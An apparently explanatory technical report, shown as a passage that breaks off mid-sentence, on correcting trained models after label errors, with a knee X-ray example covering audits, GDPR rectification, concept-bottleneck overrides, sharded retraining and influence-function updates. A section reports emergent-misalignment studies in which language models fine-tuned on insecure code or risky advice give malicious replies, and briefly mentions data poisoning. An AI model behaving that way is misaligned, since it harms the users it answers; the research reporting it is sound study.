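# Correcting a trained model when its training labels change: fixing the data versus editing the parameters

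## What it means to correct a model after training

A supervised machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, which are records that pair an input, such as an image, with the answer a person gave for it. Training uses these records to set the model's parameters, the numbers (often many millions) that determine its output for any new input. If some of the answers are later found to be wrong, the records are easy enough to repair, but the parameters still reflect the old answers. Correcting a trained model means bringing its parameters, or at least its predictions, into line with the repaired records. The obvious way is to train again from scratch, but most research on the subject is on methods that take less computation.

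Suppose a hospital group has trained a model to grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the wearing-down of a joint. Each training record holds an image, an overall grade and a few findings that a human reader marked, including whether the knee has bone spurs, small bony growths that form at the edge of a worn joint. Months after the model goes into use, a radiologist reviewing old files notices that one reader marked spurs on several hundred knees that have none. The images and other findings are fine, but the model learned from the false marks and now predicts spurs for healthy knees that resemble the ones in those files.

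### Why corrections arrive late

Errors on this scale are common. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of a collection that researchers have used since 2015 to train and test document classifiers. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The count is relevant here because 320,000 of those pages are training data, whereas most audits cover only test sets. It took eleven years to produce, partly because the original release did not define its categories. Larson and Leach had to supply criteria before they could call any label wrong.

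The estimated rate of label errors in a dataset depends on how thoroughly people check, as ImageNet, the best-known image classification dataset, shows. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets, then asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated an error rate of at least 3.3% on average. In ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images held back for testing, the workers confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flagged errors, or about 6% of the whole set. Nobody checked the images that the software hadn't flagged. When trained annotators went through the entire set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), they found about 12% of the original labels incorrect.

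Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance but could not, because new edge cases kept forcing them to revise class definitions halfway through. They conclude that errors become apparent only through annotating. A corrected label is therefore also a judgement. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared their annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same images and found error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two sets agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Two radiologists looking at a faint spur would presumably agree no more often.

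Another reason for the delay is that trained models are among the best tools for finding bad labels. The software that Northcutt and colleagues used compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that example. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. This kind of evidence does not exist until someone has trained a model, and by then the model may already be in use.

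Some bad labels are deliberate. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false records in the training set to make the model misbehave, and has an incentive to keep them hidden until training is over. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who recognises a training case as erroneous or poisoned and needs to remove its effect from the model.

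The law can also force a correction. Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. Under the French regulator CNIL's guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), this can cover wrong annotations in a training set, so an identifiable patient with a false spur mark could invoke it. The right also applies to the model, unless the model is anonymous. The CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy, lets developers collect requests for a periodic retraining, and accepts filters on the model's output where retraining would be disproportionate. Developers have one month to respond, which they can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, has gone further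 on outputs. Its draft guidelines on web scraping (EDPB, 2026) apply the duty of accuracy to any personal data a marketed model is expected to produce. Whether a person can insist on retraining is unsettled. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts legal scholars who find a basis for such a demand with the CNIL, which allows refusal on grounds of cost, though that discussion concerns the related right to erasure. Some false outputs do not come from false records. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* describes a complaint, now with Ireland's regulator, over a ChatGPT output that falsely named a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. The article treats such outputs as new fabrications, which would leave no training label to correct.

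### What a changed label does to training

Write each training record as $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, with the image $x_i$ and the label $y_i$, and write $\theta$ for the parameters. A loss function $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ measures how badly the model's prediction for $x_i$ misses $y_i$. Training looks for the parameters that make the sum of these losses as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

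Two derivatives of this sum appear often below. The gradient is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. Ordinary training computes the gradient, or estimates it from a few records, takes a small step downhill, and repeats this many times. At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. The less the loss curves, the further a given change in the labels can shift the minimum, so even a small change can shift it a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

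Now let $Z$ be the set of records with a wrong label and $\tilde Z$ the same records with the right one. Swapping one set for the other gives the corrected dataset. The model that results from training on it from scratch is the retrained model, and Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, express the change as a subtraction and an addition:

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta) \;-\; \sum_{z \in Z} \ell(z;\theta) \;+\; \sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \ell(\tilde z;\theta) \Big]$$

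The hospital group could also do only the subtraction, by deleting the bad records. Much of the neighbouring field of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen records from a trained model, does this. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, treats rectification as erasure followed by the inclusion of new data, which matches the formula. Adding the new data accounts for much of the correction, as a single record is enough to show.

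Suppose a knee without spurs is labelled as having them, and the trained model gives spurs a probability of 0.8. With the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that image equals the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for spurs and 0 for none. The wrong label therefore contributes a slope of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, a weak pull towards predicting spurs even more confidently. Deleting the record removes this slope, a change of 0.2. Correcting the label replaces it with a slope of 0.8 in the opposite direction, a change of 1. If the model had fitted the wrong label almost perfectly, with a probability of 0.99, deletion would change the slope by only 0.01, while correction would still change it by 1. The more closely a model has fitted a wrong label, the less immediate effect deletion has compared with correction.

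Deletion also wastes data, because it removes the genuine knee image and its other genuine findings along with the false mark. Warnecke and colleagues argue that removing whole records when only a label or a feature is wrong degrades the model needlessly. Hu and colleagues make the same point about medical imaging, where each record is slow and expensive to acquire. Deletion remains the right choice when nobody knows the true label, the image itself is forged, or the person concerned wants the data gone.

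### Why retraining is the standard, and what it costs

Retraining from scratch on the corrected dataset produces a model with no trace of the replaced labels. Methods that use less compute can't guarantee this as simply, so researchers usually judge them by how close they come to the retrained model. The remaining difference, measured in parameters or predictions, is the approximation error. In practice, it is equally important to compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one, which needs no further compute. A correction that does not improve on the uncorrected model is not worth applying.

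Retraining repeats the entire learning process even when only a handful of labels have changed. Shrishak considers it workable for small models but very expensive for large ones, and Hu and colleagues call it prohibitive for large models. The developer must also still have the original data. Warnecke and colleagues point out that privacy rules may not allow anyone to keep it indefinitely, and a system that learns from a continuous stream may never have stored all of it. The CNIL does not require developers who cannot identify the people in a training set to keep the data just so that they can retrain later.

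Retraining also repairs only one model. Other organisations may have adapted the old model and passed it on, and their versions keep what it learned from the old labels. Graßhoff and colleagues call such derivatives "models in the dark" when nobody can properly trace them. If a clinic has adapted the knee model to its own scanner, its patients won't benefit from the hospital group's better model until someone tells the clinic to replace its version.

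The retrained model is also a less definite target than the formula suggests. For simple models whose loss has a single minimum, training on the same corrected dataset always leads to the same model. But a neural network's loss has many minima, and training visits the records in random order, so, as Shrishak notes, the same algorithm and data can produce different models. Two knee models retrained on the same error-free data may give different predictions for a borderline patient. The error of an approximate correction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two full retrainings would differ.

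### Data-level and model-level correction

Without training from scratch, the hospital group can correct either the data or the model's parameters. Data-level correction changes a record and lets ordinary training make any change to the parameters. For instance, the group might correct the spur marks and then fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it from its existing parameters on the corrected data. Model-level correction computes a change to the parameters directly, without an ordinary training run. It may estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced, or it may rewrite the particular weights that produce the false spurs.

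The term "data level" has a second meaning, which comes from concept bottleneck models. These models predict in two steps. In the knee example, the first part of the model (the concept predictor) takes the X-ray and outputs human-readable concepts, such as whether there are spurs and whether the joint space is narrowed. The second part (the label predictor) computes the grade from those concepts alone, usually as a weighted sum, so a radiologist can see which findings led to the grade. Each training record therefore contains the image, the concepts and the grade, and the false spur marks are errors in the concepts.

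If the model wrongly predicts spurs for a patient, the radiologist can also set that concept to "absent", and the label predictor then computes a new grade. This correction, called test-time intervention, fixes a single prediction but doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model is likely to make the same mistake on a similar knee.

Hu and colleagues write that their editable concept bottleneck models take rectification "from the data level to the model level", a sentence that Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*. "Data level" in that sentence means overriding one value in one prediction, not cleaning the training set, since the method itself starts from corrected training records. (Lin and colleagues also use "data-level" to describe adding or removing whole records.) This report counts both cleaning and overriding as data-level correction,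 because in each case someone changes a value and nobody computes a change to the parameters. A repaired training label can affect every later prediction once the model is retrained, while an override applies only to the patient it was made for.

Model-level correction is meant to change a model as broadly as retraining would, but with less computation, and most of the disagreement is about whether it can. Researchers dispute how large the approximation error is, especially in deep networks, where the mathematical guarantees available for simpler models do not apply. They also disagree about what a method should aim for when an audit has found only some of the wrong labels, because retraining on a partly corrected dataset teaches the model the remaining errors again. A third dispute is whether a correction worked out on one group of cases carries over to others with the same fault without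 spoiling correct predictions.

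## Correcting the data and leaving the rest to ordinary training

The simplest way for the hospital group to use its corrected spur marks is to put them into the training set and train. This avoids having to compute a parameter change, which requires predicting how a network with millions of parameters would have turned out on different data. Errors in such a prediction are hard to spot. A changed record is much easier to check, because a second radiologist can look at the knee and judge whether the new mark is right.

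Changes to records are also easy to undo, which is useful because corrected labels can be wrong too. If the reviewer mistook a real spur for a shadow on the film, the group restores the old label and trains again. A direct change to the weights may shift thousands of predictions, and nobody can tell from the weights which part of the change came from which patient.

Corrected records also remain useful after the model is replaced. The group can train a different kind of network on them next year, and the clinic that adapted the old model to its own scanner can use them too. Methods that edit parameters need access to the parameters of the specific model being corrected, and many also rely on assumptions about the shape of the loss.

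The drawback is the computation. For a single patient's grade, though, there is almost none.

### Overriding one value in one prediction

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied test-time intervention on a model very like the hospital group's. They developed and tested it with 36,369 records from a collection of knee X-rays. Its first part, $g$, is an image network that turns an X-ray $x$ into ten concept values, for bone spurs, joint-space narrowing, calcification and so on. Its second part, $f$, is a small network that turns those ten values into a severity grade from 0 to 3:

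$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_{10})$$

The radiologist reads the ten values next to the image. If she thinks that the value for spurs, $\hat c_j$, is wrong, she replaces it with her own value $c_j$ and leaves the other nine alone. Then $f$ runs again:

$$\hat y_{\text{new}} = f(\hat c_1, \dots, c_j, \dots, \hat c_{10})$$

Suppose $f$ computes the grade as a weighted sum in which spurs have a weight of 0.4, and $g$ gives a spur score of 2 to a knee that has none. Changing the score to 0 lowers the grade by 0.8, without running the image through $g$ again. The radiologist can undo the correction by re-entering the old score.

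In the experiments, a program rather than a radiologist substituted the true concept values from the dataset, in a fixed order that Koh and colleagues had chosen using separate validation data. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the substituted values came from a single radiologist's reading, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though they add that only studies with people could settle this.

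How well the override works depends on how the two parts were trained. When no concept values are replaced, an $f$ trained on the true values has a slightly higher error (0.435) than one trained on $g$'s predictions (0.418). Once all ten values are replaced, it has the lower error, because it then receives the kind of input it was trained on. In another version, Koh and colleagues trained both parts together and put heavy weight on getting the grade right. Its concept values drifted away from their intended meaning, and substituting the true ones made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. Overrides also helped less when $f$ was a weighted sum than when it was a small network, which is a drawback because a weighted sum is the easiest kind of label predictor for a clinician to read. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

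In later work, correcting concepts has improved accuracy more consistently. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty against leakage, which is extra information about the image hidden in the concept values. With the penalty, accuracy rose each time another group of concepts was corrected. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the concepts are words in a caption, and a text classifier with fixed parameters reads the caption. Adding one correct concept raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. These figures are better read as an upper limit, because the experimenters chose the concept by looking up the true class, which a user unsure of the class cannot do.

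A wrong override hurts accuracy as much as a correct one helps. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports a test on medical ultrasound in which every concept score above a threshold was set to zero. At the lowest threshold, which removed the most evidence, diagnostic accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.4%.

An override can also have no effect. The model in *Knee-xRAI* (2026) grades knee X-rays from measured features but has a second route from the image to the grade. On 1,656 test images, its agreement with the human grades was 0.844, where 1 is perfect. Blanking the joint-space features lowered this to 0.741, while blanking the bone-spur features lowered it only to 0.839. A radiologist who corrected a false spur in such a model would usually get the same grade. Koh and colleagues had warned about this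 kind of side route, since the same mistaken evidence in the image can still affect the grade after the concept is corrected.

Large language models allow a similar correction without concepts. A user can put worked examples in the prompt, and the model follows them with its parameters unchanged. A wrong label in an example therefore distorts the answer, and correcting it takes effect at once. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave a model with 2.7 billion parameters ten examples for judging whether two sentences mean the same. Its accuracy was 78.4% with correct labels and 51.5% when they corrupted half the labels in the pool of examples. They then trained a smaller model on a correctly labeled tenth of the data and used it to repair the labels before the examples went into the prompt, which brought accuracy back to 76.2%.

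### Retraining all of the model or part of it

To stop the false spurs at their source rather than patient by patient, the group has to correct the training records and train the model on them.

Full retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports one test on small photographs with an unusually bad set of crowd workers' labels. The first model reached 72.1% accuracy. An audit of that model flagged 29.8% of the training records, and 97.5% of those had wrong labels. Retraining without the flagged records raised accuracy to 89.1%, compared with 73.0% after removing the same number of records at random. On a clean version of the dataset, the audit flagged almost nothing and accuracy barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.3%.

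This test deleted the bad records instead of relabeling them, and retraining after deletion can produce a worse model than the uncorrected one. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) replaced 60% of a training set's images with pictures of things outside its ten classes and gave them arbitrary labels. The model trained on this mixture scored 95.1%, but retraining without the foreign images lowered the score to 91.0%. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that the foreign images helped the network learn general visual features whatever their labels, and that the smaller dataset did not make up for losing them. The images with false spur marks differ because each shows a real knee and has a correct label to restore.

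Retraining takes less computation if the developer arranges the original training so that each record affects only part of the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for this called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), designed for people who want their data deleted. The developer divides the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the data one slice at a time and saving the parameters before each new slice. The models vote on each prediction. To delete a record, the developer finds its shard, loads the parameters saved before its slice and retrains only that model from there. To correct a record, the developer would put the repaired version in the same place before retraining. The result has no approximation error relative to retraining the whole collection of models, because the affected part has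 been trained on the corrected data.

Most of the saving comes from the shards. With 20 of them, one changed record touches a twentieth of the data. Slicing adds less than it may seem to. If each stage trains for the same number of passes on all the slices introduced so far, the late stages are the longest, and the late stages are the ones that nearly every correction has to repeat. With $R$ equal slices and a record equally likely to be in any of them, the average share of a shard's training that must run again is

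$$\frac{2R+1}{3R}$$

which is about 67% for 50 slices and never falls below two thirds.

Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each to handle eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by retraining from scratch, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two points in both cases. On ImageNet, the same setup was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points (counting an answer as right if the true class was among the model's top five) because each model was trained on too little data for a hard task. Starting each shard's model from a network already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points.

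The gain from sharding disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards. This is a serious limit for the hospital group, because several hundred false marks scattered at random over 20 shards would affect every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues also describe a version for developers who can guess which records will be withdrawn and group them together. A hospital could do something similar by sorting its files by reader, so that one careless reader's errors all fall in one shard. It would have to do this before training, because SISA can't help a group that has already trained a single model on all its data.

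### Continuing from the old weights

Such a group can still fine-tune, which is usually far quicker than retraining. Santana and Cordeiro compared five ways of repairing an image classifier after someone has identified the bad records. Each used ten passes over data, compared with 100 or 200 for the original training. The simplest was fine-tuning on the good records alone. When the wrong labels confused similar-looking classes, fine-tuning came very close to full retraining. When 80% of labels were random, a more elaborate method did better.

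Another method gives each bad record a random label and then fine-tunes on all the data. Its results were among the steadiest. On a large set of food photographs with real labelling errors, it reached 73.1%, about one point below retraining, and took 41 minutes compared with 422 for retraining. Santana and Cordeiro ran that experiment only once. None of the five methods they compared used the correct labels, even in tests where they had introduced the errors themselves and so knew the answers. If random labels do this well, correct ones should do at least as well.

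An older worry about fine-tuning concerns the starting point. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a dataset until they had fitted it, then continued training on the whole dataset. They compared this "warm start" with training on the whole dataset from random weights. Both reached the same accuracy on the training images, but the warm-started networks did worse on new ones. The table gives validation accuracy in percent, with the same optimiser throughout.

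| Dataset | Model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deep image network | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep image network | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logistic regression | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| SVHN | Deep image network | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| SVHN | Logistic regression | 22.4 | 22.2 |

Continuing from old weights barely harms logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, but a deep network can settle in a different and worse minimum. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to make the final network worse. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap with a network trained from scratch, but training then took about as long as starting over. The final weights also bore little relation to the old ones, so the first round of training was in effect lost.

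Ash and Adams found a cheap remedy that they called "shrink and perturb". Before the new round of training, multiply every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Shrinking the weights leaves most of the network's answers unchanged but makes it less confident in them. The lower confidence evens out the gradients, which after an ordinary warm start are much larger for unfamiliar records than for those the network has already fitted.

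Later experiments mostly support this. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that plain continued training was slower and less accurate than starting from scratch, and that shrink and perturb reversed both results. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), shrink and perturb or resetting only the last layer sometimes beat a fresh start on a larger network, and a newer way of rescaling the weights did as well or better. So a warm start need not reduce accuracy if the developer also rescales or partly resets the weights.

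It is less clear how far this applies to corrected labels. Ash and Adams doubled the dataset halfway through, whereas the hospital group would keep all its images and change a few hundred labels. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks keep more of their ability to learn when the data change gradually than when they change abruptly, which suggests that a small correction should do less harm than doubling the dataset. However, the old model has learned something false, not just something incomplete, and that may be harder to correct.

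*Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what to expect when real records are corrected. It uses a US database in which staff read coroners' and police notes on suicides and record the circumstances, such as a recent family crisis. Only 5% of cases had a second reader. The researchers flagged 159 of Ohio's 1,077 family-crisis labels as suspect, and two trained annotators who reviewed them found that 89 were wrong. In 87 of these, the original reader had missed a crisis that the notes described.

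Wang and colleagues then trained a language model to detect the crises, using Ohio's records either before or after those of other states. They measured its performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Correcting the 89 labels raised the score on Ohio's test cases from 0.679 to 0.714. The score on other states' cases rose from 0.691 to 0.733, which is stronger evidence because nobody had changed those states' labels. The gain appeared with either training order.

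In a separate experiment, deleting all 159 flagged records raised the score on other states by 0.018, less than half the gain from correction. Deletion also removed 70 records whose labels were right. The result on order is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it looks, because a model trained on Ohio's corrected records last was never trained on the wrong versions and so did not have to unlearn them.

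### Repairing a language model with good examples

In one OpenAI experiment, the model did have something to unlearn. Fine-tuning a large language model on narrowly bad answers, such as computer code with hidden security holes, can make it give malicious or unethical replies to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples (a summary table in the paper gives 200), the share of misaligned answers on their test questions had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% after the same number of steps.

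The researchers' account of the damage helps to explain how 120 good examples could outweigh 6,000 bad ones. They found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona", and the insecure code had strengthened these patterns. On this account, the bad data had mostly strengthened a character that the model already contained, and a little good data was enough to weaken it again.

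The specific habit of writing insecure code was harder to remove. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and on a wider set of tests some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. Marking false spurs is also a specific learned habit, so the hospital group should not expect 120 good X-rays to remove it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues say only that this particular kind of misalignment is easy to reverse.

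*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, casts doubt on how quickly such repairs work and how long they last. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the results looked even better than OpenAI's. Forty safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the repaired model could be misaligned again. A quick repair may therefore reflect some surface feature of the good examples, and a repair gives no lasting protection against the next batch of bad data. The model, the data and the training method all differ from OpenAI's, so the study does not show that the GPT-4o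 repair had the same flaw.

The damage varies considerably from model to model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models learned their intended task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training earlier avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on that task. A developer who saved copies of the model during training may therefore do better to return to an earlier one than to train the damage out.

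### Choosing which labels to check first

All of this assumes somebody has found the errors. The hospital group has tens of thousands of files and perhaps one radiologist with a free afternoon a week, so it matters which files she reviews first.

The most common approach is to rank labels by how strongly they conflict with the predictions of a model that was not trained on them. In the death-investigation study, Wang, Zhou and colleagues split the records into five parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four. They repeated this five times with different random splits and flagged the labels that conflicted with the predictions all five times. Of the 159 flagged labels, 89 were wrong, so the annotators spent a little under half their effort on labels that were right. In the ImageNet audit described earlier, almost the same share of flagged labels were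 wrong.

This works best for isolated slips. If one reader habitually marks spurs that are not there, and most of the training files are that reader's, the model learns the habit and its predictions match the false marks. Ohio's errors were also almost all in one direction, and they were found after the researchers had combined Ohio's records with those of other states. The hospital group could likewise train a model on the other readers' files and check where its predictions differ from this reader's marks.

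*COLUR* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier, sound version of a model to repair it after further training on a batch of badly labelled data. The method compares the two versions' predictions on that batch. Where they disagree, it scores the record by the square root of the product of their confidences, which is high only if both versions are confident. It then pushes the later version away from its answers on those records and retrains it on labels derived from both versions. On a set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 87.7% when a quarter of the new labels were wrong, and from 45.8% to 84.1% when three quarters were wrong.

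No person checks the labels in that procedure, or in the one that *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses for pictures of weeds in fields. Each label is a box around a plant, together with the plant's name. The program compares these labels with the boxes a detector predicts, corrects them and retrains the same detector. When Yu and colleagues deliberately corrupted 5% of the boxes in one dataset, the program found 95% of the missing boxes, 86% of the wrong names and 80% of the slightly misplaced boxes. They acknowledge that correcting labels from a model's predictions can entrench the model's own mistakes. The knee model predicts spurs on healthy knees, so correcting its labels this way to save the radiologist's time could entrench that error.

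The other approach is to ask which correction would help the model most. Wu, Weimer and Davidson (2021), in *CHEF*, estimate how much the loss on a trusted validation set would change if a given record had a different label. Write $z$ for the record as it stands, $\tilde z$ for the same record with the proposed label, $H$ for the Hessian of the training loss, and $L_{\text{val}}$ for the loss on the validation set. If all records carry equal weight, the estimate is

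$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \big[\nabla \ell(\tilde z;\hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the training gradient that the new label would cause. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$, which accounts for the curvature of the loss, gives an estimated shift in the parameters. The validation gradient then converts that shift into an estimated change in validation loss. The most negative results go to the top of the list. Wu and colleagues calculate this change for every possible label of every unchecked record, so the reviewer receives a suggested label with the record.

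The two rankings can differ widely. As in the earlier single-record example, correcting a yes-or-no label changes the slope by 1 however confident the model was. A record ranks higher on Wu and colleagues' list when it resembles the cases that the model gets wrong in validation. A blatant error on an unusual knee may rank low, since correcting it would help few other patients. The formula also does not depend on whether the proposed label is true. Changing a correct label would sometimes lower the validation loss too, so a person has to look at the image before anyone changes the record.

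The formula uses the same kind of parameter estimate that data-level correction otherwise avoids, but here a bad estimate only makes the radiologist check the wrong file. Wu and colleagues recommend checking labels in small batches and updating both the model and the ranking after each batch. This gave better models for the same number of checked labels and let the reviewers stop once the model was good enough. Their method assumes a loss with a single minimum, such as that of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which the deep network that looks for spurs does not have. It also needs a validation set whose labels the group can trust. If the reader who marked the false spurs also marked the validation images, the ranking will favour the changes that best reproduce that reader's mistakes.

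## Estimating the retrained model with one parameter update

Fine-tuning moves a model towards its corrected version in many small steps, each of which needs a new gradient. If the training loss has a simple enough shape near the old parameters, the hospital group can calculate roughly where those steps would end and move the parameters there in one update. The calculation uses the old parameters, the records whose labels changed and the curvature of the training loss. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to rank labels for checking, but here the hospital group uses it to change the model.

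### Deriving the update

Take one record $z$ with a wrong label, and let $\tilde z$ be the same record with the right one. Add both to the original loss, giving the corrected record a weight of $\epsilon$ and the wrong one a weight of $-\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(\tilde z;\theta) - \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) \Big]$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0, nothing has changed, so the minimum is at the old parameters $\hat\theta$. When $\epsilon$ is 1, the wrong label cancels out and the right one counts in full, so the minimum is at the retrained model's parameters. In between, the record counts partly as a knee with spurs and partly as a knee without. No real dataset looks like that, but it lets the minimum move smoothly even though the label itself jumps from 1 to 0. Koh and Liang (2017) point out that the formula can therefore handle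 label changes as well as small changes to an image. Their paper, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this technique from statistics to wide attention in machine learning.

At each of these minimums the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\big[\nabla\ell(\tilde z;\theta(\epsilon)) - \nabla\ell(z;\theta(\epsilon))\big] = 0$$

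Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to 0. The first sum depends on $\epsilon$ only through the parameters, so it contributes the Hessian $H$ multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second part contributes the bracket, since its other term still has a factor of $\epsilon$ and vanishes. Solving for the rate gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(\tilde z;\hat\theta) - \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)\big]$$

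This is the influence function for a label swap. To get an update from it, assume that the parameters keep moving in the same direction and at the same rate until $\epsilon$ reaches 1. With several wrong records $Z$ and their corrected versions $\tilde Z$, the brackets simply add up:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - H^{-1}\Big[\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla\ell(\tilde z;\hat\theta) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)\Big]$$

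Warnecke and colleagues call this the second-order update because the Hessian consists of second derivatives. Koh and Liang average the losses instead of summing them, which adds a factor of $1/n$ and makes the Hessian $n$ times smaller. These two changes cancel, so the update is the same.

The derivation requires $\hat\theta$ to be a true minimum and the Hessian to be invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both conditions once training has converged, and researchers can bound the error for such models. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition. Even when both hold, the update is exact only if the path from 0 to 1 is straight.

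### A correction worked by hand

The path is straight in the simplest case. Fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to three records with $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $y = 1, 2, 0$, using the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. The last label is wrong and should be 3. Least squares gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 0}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

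so one bad label has pulled the slope well below its proper value. The gradient for a single record is $x(\theta x - y)$. For the third record this is $3(3\hat\theta - 3)$ with the right label and $3(3\hat\theta - 0)$ with the wrong one, a difference of −9. The Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, 14. The update is therefore

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{5}{14} - \frac{-9}{14} = 1$$

Retraining gives the same answer because $y = x$ passes through all three corrected points. The estimate is exact because the parameter that minimizes the loss for any weight $\epsilon$ is $(5 + 9\epsilon)/14$, which is linear in $\epsilon$.

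The formula is less accurate when the bad record is deleted. The two remaining points also lie on $y = x$, so retraining without the third record again gives a slope of 1. But if the update only subtracts the wrong record's gradient, 45/14, the new slope is $5/14 + 45/196$, or about 0.59. Deletion removes the record's input as well as its label, which lowers the curvature of the loss from 14 to 5, but the formula still divides by 14. A Newton step divides by the curvature of the new loss, 5, and gives exactly 1.

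Changing a label does not change the curvature (Hessian) of a squared-error loss or of the logistic regression loss, which depends only on the image and the predicted probability. For these models, the influence-function update and the Newton step are therefore identical when only labels change. This makes the method better suited to the hospital group's false spur marks than to the deletions that most unlearning research addresses. The advantage is only partial in a deep network, where the full Hessian depends on the labels.

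### Using a step size instead of the Hessian

A cheaper version, which Warnecke and colleagues call the first-order update, replaces the inverse Hessian with a small number $\tau$:

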